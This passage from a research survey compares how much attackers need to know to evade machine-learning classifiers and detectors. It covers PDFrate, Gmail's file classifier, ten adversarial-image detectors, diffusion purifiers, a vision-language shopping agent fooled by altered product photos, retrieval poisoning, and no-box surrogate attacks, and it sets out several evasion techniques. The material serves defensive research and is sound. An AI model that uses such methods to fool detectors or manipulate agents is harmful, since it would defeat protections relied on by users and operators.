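The attackers of PDFrate knew 135 of its 202 features, or 67%, which is close to the 62% in the digit experiment. Even so, the gradient attack that used only those features and substitute data lowered the scores of 99 of 100 malicious files to below 50%.

Part of the explanation is that the attackers of PDFrate pushed their files as far towards the benign class as they could, or copied the feature values of real benign files. Small errors in the surrogate therefore mattered less than they did for JSMA, which stops at the boundary. The PDFrate attackers also had an easier task, because a malicious file only has to look benign, while JSMA had to turn a digit into a specific one of the nine other digits.

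Šrndić and Laskov's substitute data came from different sources than PDFrate's training set, and the attack still worked. The MNIST attackers who had to train a surrogate usually failed, even though they had most or all of the real training data. A shortage of data therefore can't explain the difference between the two experiments.

It also matters which features were secret. PDFrate's 67 undocumented features came from the same files as the documented ones, and a copy of the classifier built without them could predict PDFrate's scores well, so they seem to have added little that an attacker needed.

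### Hidden inputs in Gmail's file classifier

JSMA and a three-layer network for MNIST were already modest choices in 2018, and attackers have since developed much better ways to transfer attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) used one of them on Magika, a network that helps Gmail decide which malware scanner should examine an attachment. Google had published the model, and the researchers asked how well a private version would resist attackers who had the public one, its training code and similar data.

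The first test covered the case missing from the digit experiment, in which the target differs from the surrogate only in the randomness of training. An attacker with the exact network could get 90% of files misclassified by changing 10 bytes, but an attacker with a single retrained copy could get only 35% misclassified. Losing only the parameters therefore lowered the success rate by 55 points, which supports the view that hidden pixels did not cause much of the collapse on MNIST.

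The attacker could recover most of this loss by training several surrogates and looking for changes that fooled all of them. A change that works on many surrogates is less likely to depend on the quirks of one. As the number of surrogates grew, the attack's success rate came close to that of an attacker with the real parameters.

Nasr and colleagues then hid part of the feature extraction. Magika normally reads 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of a file. The private version still read 1,536 bytes in total, but started each segment at a secret position and changed the segments' lengths. The attacker knew the general method and trained surrogates with random positions and lengths.

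Hiding the features helped a lot against an attacker with one surrogate, but with up to 4,096 surrogates, the attack's success rate rose above 90%. An attacker who could first send test files to the target and see how it classified them could narrow down the positions and needed fewer surrogates.

Scrambling the input with a secret key worked much better. The defended version put each block of 16 bytes through one round of AES, a standard cipher, before it reached the network. The attacker knew about the scrambling but not the key, and trained 512 surrogates with keys of their own. Few of the resulting attacks transferred. A well-resourced attacker needed to change 50 bytes to reach a 20% success rate, and some of those successes may have been ordinary errors, because random changes to many bytes also caused misclassifications.

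The two tests used different numbers of surrogates, so they aren't perfectly comparable. Still, there is a plausible reason why hiding the key was an effective defense and hiding the positions wasn't. Two versions of Magika that start reading a hundred bytes apart read mostly the same bytes, so a surrogate built on a wrong guess is still useful. But two different keys turn the same file into quite different inputs, so learning to fool a network with one key helps little against a network with another.

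The key also fits Kerckhoffs' principle better than a secret list of features, because Google can publish the whole method and, if the key leaks, choose another and retrain the network. The defense reduces accuracy, and more rounds of AES reduce it further, so Nasr and colleagues used only one. Google has since deployed the defense in Gmail. It doesn't protect against an attacker who obtains the key, and an attacker who can make enough queries could still get around it.

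### When the attacker gets feedback

Queries can also help an attacker who has the wrong features. *REPLICANT* uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker to choose which pieces of harmless code to add to a malicious Android app and when to submit the app to the detector, which returns only a label. The table compares this attacker, who can make up to 20 queries per app, with one who prepares apps on the surrogate and submits them without further changes. The surrogate and target are always trained on separate data.

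| Surrogate and target | Prepared apps | With up to 20 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Same architecture and features | 59.4% | 96.6% |
| Different architecture | 44.7% | 87.4% |
| Different features | 42.5% | 78.8% |

Without queries, the attacker lost 17 points from having the wrong features and 15 from having the wrong architecture. With queries, the losses were 18 and 9, so feedback reduced the loss from the wrong architecture but not from the wrong features. *REPLICANT* explains that adding a feature the target doesn't extract has no effect, however many times the attacker tries. The worst results tended to involve the smallest feature set, especially when the surrogate used it. That set has 379 features, while the other two have 10,000 and 11,912, so an attacker trained on it has learned to change only a small part of what the larger detectors use.

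This moderately supports keeping features secret, but even the attacker with the wrong features evaded detection almost four times out of five. The three feature sets overlap, so a detector with features unlike any in public use might do better.

With enough feedback, an attacker may gain little from seeing the classifier's features. *Adversarial RL for Port-Scan Evasion* (North, Kaluskar and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on detectors of port scans, in which an intruder probes a machine to find out which network services it runs. The attacker chose the delay before each probe, its type and its size, and learned from the detector's verdict. It made 10,000 probes in training. North and colleagues let it see none of the detector's 154 features, the 20 most important, or all of them. The table shows how often its probes passed as normal in the last 50 rounds.

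| Detector | No features | 20 features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 92.9% | 61.9% | 76.9% |
| Convolutional network | 84.3% | 84.9% | 98.1% |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 97.6% | 96.3% | 98.3% |

An attacker that saw all the features did clearly better than one that saw none against the convolutional network, about the same against the perceptron, and worse against the decision trees. The extra information probably made learning harder. An attacker without features only has to find one combination of delay, type and size that usually passes, while one with features has to learn how to respond to a changing set of numbers with the same 10,000 probes.

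The result for 20 features against the decision trees is also unstable, with a standard deviation of 19 points over three runs. In two of the three runs without features, the attacker made the same sequence of choices against all three detectors because of how North and colleagues set the random seeds. The first column, where the attacker saw no features, therefore largely shows one strategy tested on three detectors. That strategy still passed at least 84% of the time on average.

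## Ten detectors of adversarial images: does the attacker know of the defense?

An attacker can have an exact copy of a classifier and still not know that a second program checks the classifier's inputs. Liang, Li and colleagues (2017) call such an attacker defense-unaware in *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction*. They explain that many organizations use a published network unchanged. Anyone can download and study the same network, but an organization can put its own filter in front of it without telling anyone.

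Liang and colleagues designed a filter that coarsens an image's pixel values and also blurs the more complex images. Their detector flags an image if filtering changes how the network classifies it. It missed 5% of 21,673 adversarial images from attacks that didn't take the filter into account, while attacks designed to evade it succeeded 67% of the time.

Carlini and Wagner (2017) ran a broader test in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. They took ten published methods for detecting adversarial images and considered three attackers:

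- The defense-unaware attacker knows everything about the classifier but doesn't know that there is a detector.
- The partly informed attacker also knows what type of detector it is and how its designers trained it, but has neither its trained parameters nor its exact training data.
- The fully informed attacker knows both the classifier and the detector completely.

Carlini and Wagner use "zero-knowledge" for an attacker who doesn't know of the defense, although this attacker can read every weight in the classifier. Biggio and Roli use the same term for an attacker who can only query the classifier. In the extended notation, Carlini and Wagner's attacker is (D, X, f, w, m̂) and Biggio and Roli's is (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ). The success rate of one attacker therefore does not indicate the success rate of the other.

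In the survey *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021) keep Carlini and Wagner's meaning but make it harder to misread. They describe each attacker's knowledge of the classifier (white-box, grey-box or black-box) separately from its knowledge of the detector (none, limited or perfect).

### Two detectors for handwritten digits

To detect adversarial images, Grosse et al. retrained the classifier with an extra class for them. Gong et al. trained a second network to separate adversarial images from ordinary ones, without changing the classifier. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt both detectors for the MNIST digits, using their own attack to make the adversarial training examples.

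That attack looks for an altered image x′ that

minimizes ‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

where

ℓ(x′) = max(best other score − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ)

Here x is the original image, t is the class the attacker wants, and Z(x′)ₜ is the network's raw score for that class. The "best other score" is the highest raw score among the remaining classes. The first term keeps the change small. The second falls as the score for t rises relative to the best other score, and stops falling once t leads by κ. With κ = 0 the network only just chooses t, while a larger κ produces a more confident mistake. The attack searches for a good value of the constant c, which balances the two terms.

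The attacker who didn't know of the defense ran this attack on the original classifier. Grosse's detector flagged 98.5% of the resulting images and classified half of the rest correctly. Gong's detector flagged 98%.

Against Grosse's detector, the fully informed attacker ran the same attack on the retrained network, with one of the ten digits as the target t, and succeeded every time. The mean distortion (the average Euclidean length of the change to the image) was 2.26, compared with 2.05 for the unprotected classifier.

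Gong's defense consists of two networks, and the attacker has to fool both with the same image. Carlini and Wagner combined them into a single function G with eleven scores:

G(x)ᵢ = Z_F(x)ᵢ for each of the ten digits

G(x)₁₁ = (Z_D(x) + 1) · (highest digit score)

Z_F(x) contains the classifier's scores and Z_D(x) is the detector's score, which is positive if the detector considers the image adversarial. Suppose the highest digit score is 10. If the detector's score is +0.5, the eleventh class gets 15 and wins, so the output of G is "adversarial". If the detector's score is −0.5, the eleventh class gets only 5, and G gives the same answer as the classifier. (This works as long as the highest digit score is positive.)

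The attacker can now treat G as an ordinary network and attack it with a digit as the target t. The attack succeeds only if that digit scores higher than the other nine digits and the eleventh class, so a successful image fools the classifier and passes the detector. This attack also succeeded every time, with a mean distortion of 2.31.

Knowing about the detector and its parameters raised the attacker's success rate from 2% or less to 100%, and required only 10% to 13% more distortion of the images. On CIFAR-10, distortion increased by less than 5%. Neither detector was much use there anyway, since catching 70% of adversarial images meant flagging 40% of ordinary ones.

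To test the partly informed attacker, Carlini and Wagner split the training set in half and trained a protected network on each half. They gave the attacker one network and tested the attacker's images on the other. The attack on Grosse's defense succeeded 98% of the time with a mean distortion of 5.3, more than twice what the fully informed attacker needed. When they repeated the test with two unprotected networks, the attack also succeeded 98% of the time, with a distortion of 5.1. Nearly all the extra distortion therefore came from attacking a classifier whose parameters the attacker didn't have, and the detector raised the distortion by only 4%. The results for Gong's detector were the same.

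### The other eight

The table summarizes the results for all ten methods. The increases in distortion are relative to an attack on an unprotected classifier.

| How the method works | Defense-unaware attacker | Fully informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a class for adversarial images | 98.5% flagged on MNIST | Always succeeds, distortion up 10% |
| Trains a separate detector | 98% flagged on MNIST | Always succeeds, distortion up 13% |
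| Trains a detector on the classifier's inner layers | 81% flagged on CIFAR-10, with 28% false alarms | Succeeds, distortion up 34% |
| Looks for unusual principal components in the image | Works on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds by leaving those components alone |
| Gives the classifier only the main principal components | Not reported | Needs less distortion than against an ordinary convolutional network |
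| Looks at principal components of inner layers | First stage flags 62% on MNIST, with 37% false alarms | Not reported |
| Compares sets of images statistically | Misses a set of 100 adversarial images | Not reported |
| Checks whether the last hidden layer resembles that of training images | Works on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds on MNIST, distortion up 86% |
| Runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off | 75% flagged on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% success, distortion up 80% on MNIST and about fivefold on CIFAR-10 |
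| Blurs the image | 80% no longer misclassified | Succeeds with no extra distortion |

Carlini and Wagner found that six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers had believed, even when the attacker didn't know about them. The designers had often tested against weak attacks. For example, the detector that uses the classifier's inner layers flagged 99% of images made with the fast gradient sign method or JSMA, but only 81% of those from Carlini and Wagner's attack, with many false alarms. A better attack was enough to defeat some of these methods, so knowing about the defense gave the attacker little further advantage.

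Other detectors worked only because the attacker had no reason to avoid them. One method detected adversarial digits by their unusually heavy use of the last principal components, the directions in which a set of images varies least. Carlini and Wagner traced the effect to the blank border of the MNIST images, where an ordinary attack changes the pixels slightly. The difference between adversarial and normal images disappeared on CIFAR-10, where the borders aren't blank. An attacker who knows what the detector measures can leave the MNIST border pixels unchanged, probably without knowing the detector's parameters.

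The method that switches off random parts of the network was the hardest to evade. It classifies an image 30 times, each time with different parts switched off, and flags the image if the answers vary too much. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it with a combined function like G, but the detector still caught 60% of the images. The measure of disagreement comes from the network's final probabilities, which vary over several orders of magnitude, so no single value of c could balance the two terms. They then used a different loss, the sum of ℓ over many fixed copies of the network, each with different parts switched off. An image that fools all the copies will probably fool the next random one. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

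The attacker had the same knowledge in both attempts. If Carlini and Wagner had stopped after the first, they might have reported that the detector caught most attacks by an attacker with full knowledge.

They also tested the partly informed attacker on three of these eight methods:

- **Inner-layer detector:** 84% of the attacks transferred from the attacker's copy to the real detector. More confident adversarial images raised this to 98%, at the cost of 28% more distortion. (The paper gives the dataset for this test as MNIST, although the rest of the experiment used CIFAR-10.)
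- **Last-hidden-layer check:** An attacker with a separate 5% of the training data succeeded with no more distortion than one who knew everything.
- **Random switching-off:** 90% of the attacks transferred, or 98% with 15% more distortion.

Knowing the type of detector therefore helped these attackers far more than knowing its parameters. It also helped that their data came from the same source as the defender's and that they knew the training procedure. But keeping the detector's weights private would have done little to protect it.

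### Which attackers are worth testing

Carlini and Wagner recommend starting with the defense-unaware attacker, which only requires running a strong existing attack. If this attack succeeds, the partly informed attacker can use it too. They then test the fully informed attacker. If that attacker fails, one with less information should also fail. The partly informed attacker is therefore worth testing only if the unaware attacker fails and the fully informed one succeeds, because only then could hiding the parameters matter.

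Inferring that a defense works because an informed attack failed is risky, as the two attempts on the randomized detector show. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists several signs that an attack has failed for technical reasons. One is that an attacker without access to the gradients does better than one with access, as happened with one of the newer PDF detectors. Another is that the attack sometimes fails even when the permitted change has no limit, since an attacker who can replace the whole image should always succeed.

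*Learning to Verify* (2026), a paper on a new detector, adds that evaluators should report how often the attack fools the classifier itself. Otherwise, a detector may get credit for stopping images that would not have fooled the classifier.

### How much of a defense an attacker can know

A "defense-aware" attacker may know only that some defense exists, what type it is, or its type, settings and trained parameters. None of Carlini and Wagner's attackers knows only that a defense exists. If the defense is randomized, an attacker can know all of this and still not know which random values it will draw for a particular image.

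Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, define a grey-box attacker as one who has the network's architecture and parameters but doesn't know about the defense. Carlini and Wagner call this attacker zero-knowledge, and most of the definitions of "grey-box" compared earlier would not fit it.

The defense transforms each image before the network classifies it, to try to remove the adversarial change. One version, total variation minimization, keeps a random half of the pixel values and reconstructs a smooth image from them. Another, image quilting, replaces each small patch with a similar one from a database of a million clean patches. On ImageNet, the attacks almost always fooled an unprotected network, but with either transformation the network classified 30% to 40% of the adversarial images correctly.

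Guo and colleagues then retrained the network on transformed images, which made the defense stronger but gave the attacker new parameters to learn. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, the retrained network with quilting was 64% accurate if the attacker had only the original network and 31% accurate if the attacker had the retrained one. The attacker didn't know about the quilting in either case. Knowing the retrained parameters was enough to halve the accuracy, perhaps partly because they reflected the images the defense produces.

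Guo and colleagues thought total variation minimization and quilting would be hard to defeat even for an attacker who knew about them. Neither has a usable gradient, so the attacker can't calculate how a change to the original image affects the network's output. Both are also random, so the attacker needs a change that works for many versions of the transformed image.

Athalye and colleagues found a way around each obstacle. If g is the transformation and f the network, the defended classifier computes f(g(x)). Since g is supposed to return an image that looks much like the original, g(x) ≈ x, and its derivative should be roughly that of a function that changes nothing. The attack uses this approximation only when computing the gradient:

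1. Apply the real transformation to the current image and run the network on the result.
2. Compute the network's gradient at the transformed image.
3. Change the original image in the direction this gradient suggests, as if the transformation had done nothing.
4. Repeat, averaging the gradient over several random draws of the transformation at each step.

Each step of the attack is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many repetitions. The attack reduced the defense's accuracy to 0%, with a root-mean-square change of only 0.005 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. The attacker knew the transformation and the probabilities of its random values, but not which values would be drawn. Randomness did not protect this defense, though it had forced attackers to make larger changes against the switching-off method.

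Athalye and colleagues applied such techniques to nine defenses from one 2018 conference. Seven relied on missing, random or unusable gradients, and the attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), Tramèr and colleagues later used similar methods to break thirteen more defenses, published between 2018 and 2020. The 2026 paper concludes that no current defense is satisfactory for deployed systems that handle images and text. Training on adversarial images still works to some extent, but it lowers accuracy on ordinary images, is hard to apply to large models and protects mainly against the type of change used in training.

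A recent experiment with JPEG compression shows what an attacker can do when they know the type of defense but not its exact setting. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) attacked a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, as it answered questions about photographs. They built perturbations to survive JPEG compression at quality levels from 60 to 95. When the defender compressed the photographs at quality 20, which is much coarser, the model still answered 66.9% of the questions correctly. Adding one perturbation designed for qualities from 10 to 95 lowered this to 57.1%. At quality 50, just outside the original range, the same addition changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

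The attacker could prepare for the coarser setting without knowing it exactly by covering a wider range. Similarly, the attack on Gmail's file classifier used surrogates with many random byte positions to make up for not knowing the real ones.

### Cleaning images with a diffusion model

A diffusion purifier is a more elaborate image transformation. It adds random noise to the image, which should drown out the adversarial change, and then removes the noise with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy images into clean ones. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), which introduced the well-known purifier DiffPure, already reported much higher accuracy against attacks prepared on the classifier alone than against attacks that took the purifier into account.

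Lin and colleagues measured the difference in November 2026 for several newer purifiers and some simpler transformations. Their target was a shopping agent built on the same vision-language model. The agent sees a web page with five products and must choose the one a user asked for. The attacker alters the photo of a wrong product to make the agent choose it. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 64 steps out of 255, which is clearly visible but leaves the product recognizable.

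The defense-unaware attacker knew the model and the task. For each page and defense, Lin and colleagues counted only the most successful of eight perturbations, three of which they had built to survive web processing such as compression and resizing. The defense-aware attacker started from one of these perturbations and ran 60 more steps through the actual defense. It used Athalye and colleagues' gradient approximation for JPEG and averaged over random draws for the randomized defenses. The table shows how often the agent still chose correctly on 60 pages.

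| Defense | Defense-unaware attacker | Defense-aware attacker |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG at quality 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Random noise | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion, one noise level throughout | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| Divide-and-Conquer diffusion purifier | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| The same purifier with more noise | 89.2% | 80.8% |

Divide-and-Conquer adds more noise to the parts of the image where the model's attention is highest. It did much better than JPEG at both levels of knowledge, but both defenses did about 30 points worse when the attacker knew about them. Some of this drop may come from the additional search, because the aware attacker got two new perturbations per page in addition to the earlier ones.

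An important difference between the last two purifiers was also clear only against the aware attacker, where extra noise improved accuracy by 23 points. Against the unaware attacks, the noise improved accuracy by less than two points, and on unaltered pages it lowered accuracy by about two, so a designer who looked only at these results might reasonably leave it out.

The accuracy figures for diffusion purifiers against aware attackers are upper bounds, because a longer or better attack could succeed more often. The attacker has to calculate gradients through a large network and through fresh noise at every step. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) found that AutoAttack generally did worse against such purifiers than ordinary projected gradient descent. It recommends combining gradient descent with averaging over the purifier's random draws.

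In *Keep It Real* (2025), the choice of attack mattered even more. One attack on a diffusion purifier used a separate network to supply the gradients and left accuracy at 69%, higher than without an attack. A second attack lowered accuracy to 28.1% on average, with an estimated worst case of 14.1%. The second attack took two days on two high-end graphics processors. An attacker may therefore know everything about a purifier and still lack the computing power to attack many images.

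### "Adaptive" or "naive"

Machine-learning papers usually call an attack "adaptive" if it takes the defense into account. Duddu and colleagues write in *SoK*, their 2026 paper on cooperating attackers, that the field "misuses" the word, because security researchers assume by default that an attacker knows the defenses. On this view, an attacker who knows the defense needs no special name, and one who doesn't should be called "naïve". They reserve "adaptive" for attackers who change later queries in response to the target's earlier outputs.

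One good reason for the default is that the design or code of many detectors is public, and attackers may be able to infer the rest or steal it by breaking into a network. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025), which studies text classifiers, makes this point and also cites Kerckhoffs' principle. In the ten-detector study, attackers who knew only the type of a detector and how to train a similar one did almost as well as those who had its parameters. A defender would therefore have to keep even the general method secret, which is impossible once it has been published.

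The older usage also conflates knowing the defense with adjusting the attack to the classifier's responses, though either can occur without the other. An attacker who sends one altered file after another to PDFrate and watches the scores is adaptive in Duddu and colleagues' sense, even without knowing what defense is in place. The fully informed attacker against Gong's detector is not adaptive in that sense, because this attacker can do all the work on a private copy and submit a single image.

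Testing against a naive attacker is still useful, because it takes little effort and was enough to expose weaknesses in six of the ten detectors. Such an attacker may also be a fair model of someone who downloads a public network and prepares images on it without suspecting that a particular company has added a filter. But it is a mistake to treat success against this attacker as evidence that the defense is secure, as happened with PDFrate's retraining defense, which withstood only the attack its designers had expected.

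Calling an attacker "informed" instead of "adaptive" would still leave unclear how much the attacker knows. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) tests a defense for systems that look up documents before answering a question, where the attacker plants misleading documents. One of its filters looks for documents that repeat the user's question word for word. The attacker knows only about this filter and leaves the question out of the planted documents. *TriShieldRAG* calls this attacker adaptive "but minimal" and warns that the results do not establish the worst case, because an attacker who knew the other filters could do more.

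## Attacks without any access to the model

In what researchers call the no-box setting, the attacker can't look inside the target model, can't send it queries and doesn't have its training set. Someone trying to get a photograph past a website's image filter may be in this position, knowing little about the filter except its purpose. By contrast, even Carlini and Wagner's least informed attacker could read every weight in the classifier. Researchers disagree about how much a no-box attacker may know.

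### Three versions of the setting

The term "no-box" goes back to *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017). It describes what Chen and colleagues considered the hardest "black-box" setting, where the attacker has only some ordinary images with their labels and may not query the target. *ZOO* mentions this setting only in passing because its own attack depends on queries, estimating the target's gradient by changing pixels slightly and comparing the resulting scores.

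In *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, Li, Guo and Chen (2020) built what they believed was the first practical attack of this kind. Their attacker can gather a few labelled images of the things the target classifies, usually no more than 20, but has neither a large dataset nor a model already trained on one.

*Adversarial Example Games* (Bose, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) allows the attacker much more. In its "NoBox" setting, short for non-interactive black-box, the attacker has a dataset similar to the target's training data and knows a family of models that the target belongs to. The family can be as broad as all DenseNets, a type of image network, or so narrow that the target is its only member, in which case the attacker has perfect knowledge without having interacted with the target. If the attacker knows the architecture, this setting is the same as LK-SD. In one experiment,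 the attacker instead has the target's training data but not its architecture, and the paper still calls the attack NoBox.

The loosest definition of an attack without access to the model comes from a contest that Google Brain organized for the 2017 NIPS machine learning conference. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) calls this setting "black box without probing". The attacker has limited or no knowledge of the target and can't query it while preparing an attack, but the definition strictly forbids only the queries. Contestants knew that the targets classified the same kinds of photographs as ImageNet, and they could enter three trial rounds to see how their attacks were doing. *Defense That Attacks* uses a similar definition, with full access to the surrogates, no queries to the target and no restriction on training data.

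| Version | What the attacker has | What the definition rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | A few labelled images from the same domain | Queries, model internals, the training set, any large dataset or model trained on one |
| Bose and colleagues | A similar dataset and the target's model family | Queries, any other knowledge of the target |
| Kurakin and colleagues | Anything they can learn without queries | Queries |

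Only the first two versions keep the training set from the attacker, and only the first makes data scarce.

### Training a surrogate on 20 images

An ordinary classifier trained on the 20 images fails as a stand-in for the target, because a deep network can memorize 20 labels without learning much about what separates the classes. Li and colleagues trained such classifiers to tell two ImageNet classes apart, using the usual precautions against overfitting. The classifiers got only 64% to 68% of new images right, where guessing would get about 50%. Images altered to fool them had little effect on real targets.

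Li and colleagues used an auto-encoder instead. This is a pair of networks, an encoder that turns an image into a set of internal features and a decoder that turns the features back into an image. An ordinary auto-encoder learns to reproduce its input. It picks up a lot about edges and textures that way, but it has no need to tell the classes apart. Li and colleagues therefore gave it a different task:

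1. Take up to 20 images from two classes, including the image to be altered.
2. Choose one image from each class at random as that class's prototype.
3. Train the auto-encoder to output the prototype of whichever class the input belongs to. Given any of the dog photographs, for example, it should produce the same one dog.

If r(x) is the auto-encoder's output for image x, and p₀ and p₁ are the two prototypes, training minimizes the average of

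‖r(xᵢ) − p(yᵢ)‖²

where p(yᵢ) is the prototype for the class of image xᵢ. The network can't do this well without distinguishing the classes. Each example also supplies a whole image of values to match instead of a single label, which is probably why there is less overfitting. The best version has 20 decoders that share one encoder, each with its own pair of prototypes. As a classifier, it got 73% of new images right.

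An auto-encoder produces images, while standard attacks need class probabilities. Li and colleagues convert the distances between the output and the prototypes into probabilities:

P(y | x) = exp(−λ‖r(x) − p_y‖²) / [exp(−λ‖r(x) − p₀‖²) + exp(−λ‖r(x) − p₁‖²)]

The constant λ is 1 in all their experiments. If the squared distance from the output to the correct prototype is 1 and the squared distance to the other is 3, the correct class gets a probability of about 0.88. If the attacker alters the image so that the two distances swap, the probability falls to 0.12, and the loss, which is −log P for the correct class, rises from 0.13 to 2.13.

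The attack has two stages. The first raises this loss with the iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM), which moves every pixel a small fixed amount in whichever direction increases the loss, and repeats this 200 times. The result, x_g, serves as a guide for the second stage, called the intermediate level attack. If h(x) stands for the encoder's features, the second stage spends 100 steps looking for a permitted image x′ that maximizes

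(h(x′) − h(x)) · (h(x_g) − h(x))

The second stage pushes the features as far as possible in the direction that the first stage found. The attacker changes only the image and uses the features to decide how. The exact guide used to set the direction seems to matter little. When Li and colleagues skipped the first stage and used an ordinary photograph from the other class as the guide, the targets' accuracy was 32.5%, compared with 31.3% for the full attack.

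### How the small surrogate compared with a large one

Li and colleagues altered 5,000 ImageNet photographs from 500 classes and tested them on eight networks trained on ImageNet. Each pixel could change by up to 0.1 or 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 26 or 20 steps out of 255. For comparison, they also attacked a ResNet-50 trained on the same 1.2 million images as the targets. The table shows the targets' average accuracy; lower is better for the attacker.

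| Surrogate | Limit of 0.1 | Limit of 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered images) | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| Classifier, 20 images | 81.3% | 81.6% |
| Ordinary auto-encoder, 20 images | 57.8% | 65.1% |
| Auto-encoder that turns rotated images upright, 20 images | 45.4% | 53.4% |
| Prototype auto-encoder, one decoder, 20 images | 33.9% | 45.7% |
| Prototype auto-encoder, 20 decoders, 20 images | 31.3% | 43.1% |
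| ResNet-50, 1.2 million images | 36.3% | 39.2% |

At the looser limit, the surrogate trained on 20 images did better than the one trained on 1.2 million against seven of the eight targets. The exception was ResNet-152, a larger relative of the pre-trained surrogate. At the tighter limit, the 20-image surrogate did worse on six of the eight. The widest gap was again on ResNet-152, which was 47% accurate against attacks from the 20-image surrogate and 34% against attacks from the pre-trained one.

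Tightening the limit on pixel changes raised the targets' accuracy by 12 points against attacks built with the small surrogate and by 3 points against those built with the large one. Many transfer experiments on ImageNet allow changes of only 16 steps out of 255, where attacks built with the small surrogate would presumably be even less effective. At the looser limit, the small surrogate's alterations could also leave visible patterns in the image.

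The comparison was probably also unfair to the large surrogate. Li and colleagues describe attacking it with 300 steps of I-FGSM and don't mention the second stage, which is meant to improve transfer. The results show that 20 images can be enough for a damaging attack, but they are weak evidence that a large training set adds nothing. There is stronger evidence that the prototype auto-encoder is a better surrogate than the small classifier. With a different method for improving transfer, the targets' accuracy was 77% on images made with the classifier and 29% on images made with the auto-encoder.

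Li and colleagues also attacked a commercial celebrity-recognition service from Clarifai, training each surrogate on 10 photographs of two people. When changes to an image were limited to 0.1, the attack reduced the service's accuracy from 100% to 15.40%, compared with 14.29% when the surrogate was a face-recognition network trained on millions of images. At a limit of 0.08, accuracy was 33.67% with the small-data surrogates and 21.85% with the face-recognition network. As on ImageNet, the surrogates trained on little data needed larger changes to be nearly as effective.

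### A game against a whole family of models

Bose and colleagues start from a different problem. An attacker who knows only the target's family can't be sure which member they will face, so they look for alterations that would work on all of them. Bose and colleagues set this up as a game between two networks. A generator g alters images within the permitted limit, and a classifier f from the family F learns to label the altered images correctly:

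max over g, min over f in F, of E[ℓ(f(g(x, y, z)), y)]

Here x is an image, y is its label and z is a random input that lets the generator alter the same image in different ways. E is the average over images and random inputs. The generator is trained to raise the classifier's loss ℓ, while the classifier is trained to lower it. In practice, Bose and colleagues add the classifier's loss on unaltered images to the objective. A real target was trained to do well on ordinary images, and without this term the attacker would train the generator against classifiers that no one would deploy.

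The linear case shows how an attack can work without a particular target. Suppose there are two classes, with labels +1 and −1, and the family consists of linear classifiers that compute w · x. If each pixel may change by up to ε, the best generator is

g(x, y) = x − y ε sign(w*)

where w* comes from the attacker's own data. The formula shifts all images of one class by the same amount in one direction and all images of the other class in the opposite direction, so that the averages of the two classes move closer together. Linear classifiers depend heavily on those averages, so every member of the family has a harder time.

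At the solution of the game, the target's average loss on the altered images is at least that of the best classifier in the family. A larger family may include a classifier that is harder to fool, so enlarging the family can only lower this guaranteed loss or leave it unchanged. Learning that the target belongs to a smaller family can therefore raise the guaranteed loss but not lower it, and the increase measures the value of knowing the architecture. The guaranteed loss may still be low if even one member of the family is robust. The proof that the game has a stable solution also requires a convex family, and neural networks of a fixed architecture do not form one.

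Bose and colleagues tested the method for attackers who knew the architecture and had data similar to the target's. On CIFAR-10, with changes of about 8 steps out of 255, the generator's images fooled ResNet-18 targets 87.0% of the time. An existing attack that randomly resizes and pads the image at each step reached 84.0%, and one that uses shifted copies of the image reached 9.1%. All these attackers had the same information, so the gap of almost 80 points between the highest and lowest rates came from the method alone.

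The game helped more when the attacker had the training data but the wrong architecture. With a VGG-16 network as the surrogate, the generator raised the error of four other architectures to between 85% and 96%, while the resizing attack raised it to between 59% and 65%. But against a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial images, the generator raised the error only from 12.9% to 21.6%.

### When the attacker can rebuild the target

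Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks* that not having the original training set makes little difference to a no-box attacker who has about as many examples as the target was trained on, because they can train a surrogate that closely resembles it. The PDFrate attackers with 10,000 substitute files were close to this position, though they also knew the features. To rule this out, Sun and colleagues require the attacker's examples to be limited, but don't set a number.

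Their own results suggest the limit would have to be low. They trained a ResNet-18 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one for each class on average. The full network generalizes badly, but its early layers, which respond to simple visual patterns, are similar to those of a network trained on far more data. Sun and colleagues therefore use the surrogate's early layers and ignore its final output. They choose a guide photograph from a different class and alter the original until its early-layer features resemble the guide's.

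They also allow for errors in these layers by finding the small feature disturbances that would most weaken the match, and altering the image so that it still matches the guide under those disturbances. The table shows the average accuracy of seven ImageNet targets at a limit of 0.1, using the same basic attack procedure in every case.

| Surrogate's training data | What the attack uses | Targets' accuracy |
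|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered images) | No attack | 67.0% |
| 1,000 images | Final output | 50.3% |
| 1,000 images | Early layers | 26.7% |
| 1,000 images | Early layers, allowing for errors | 17.4% |
| 1.2 million images | Final output | 14.3% |

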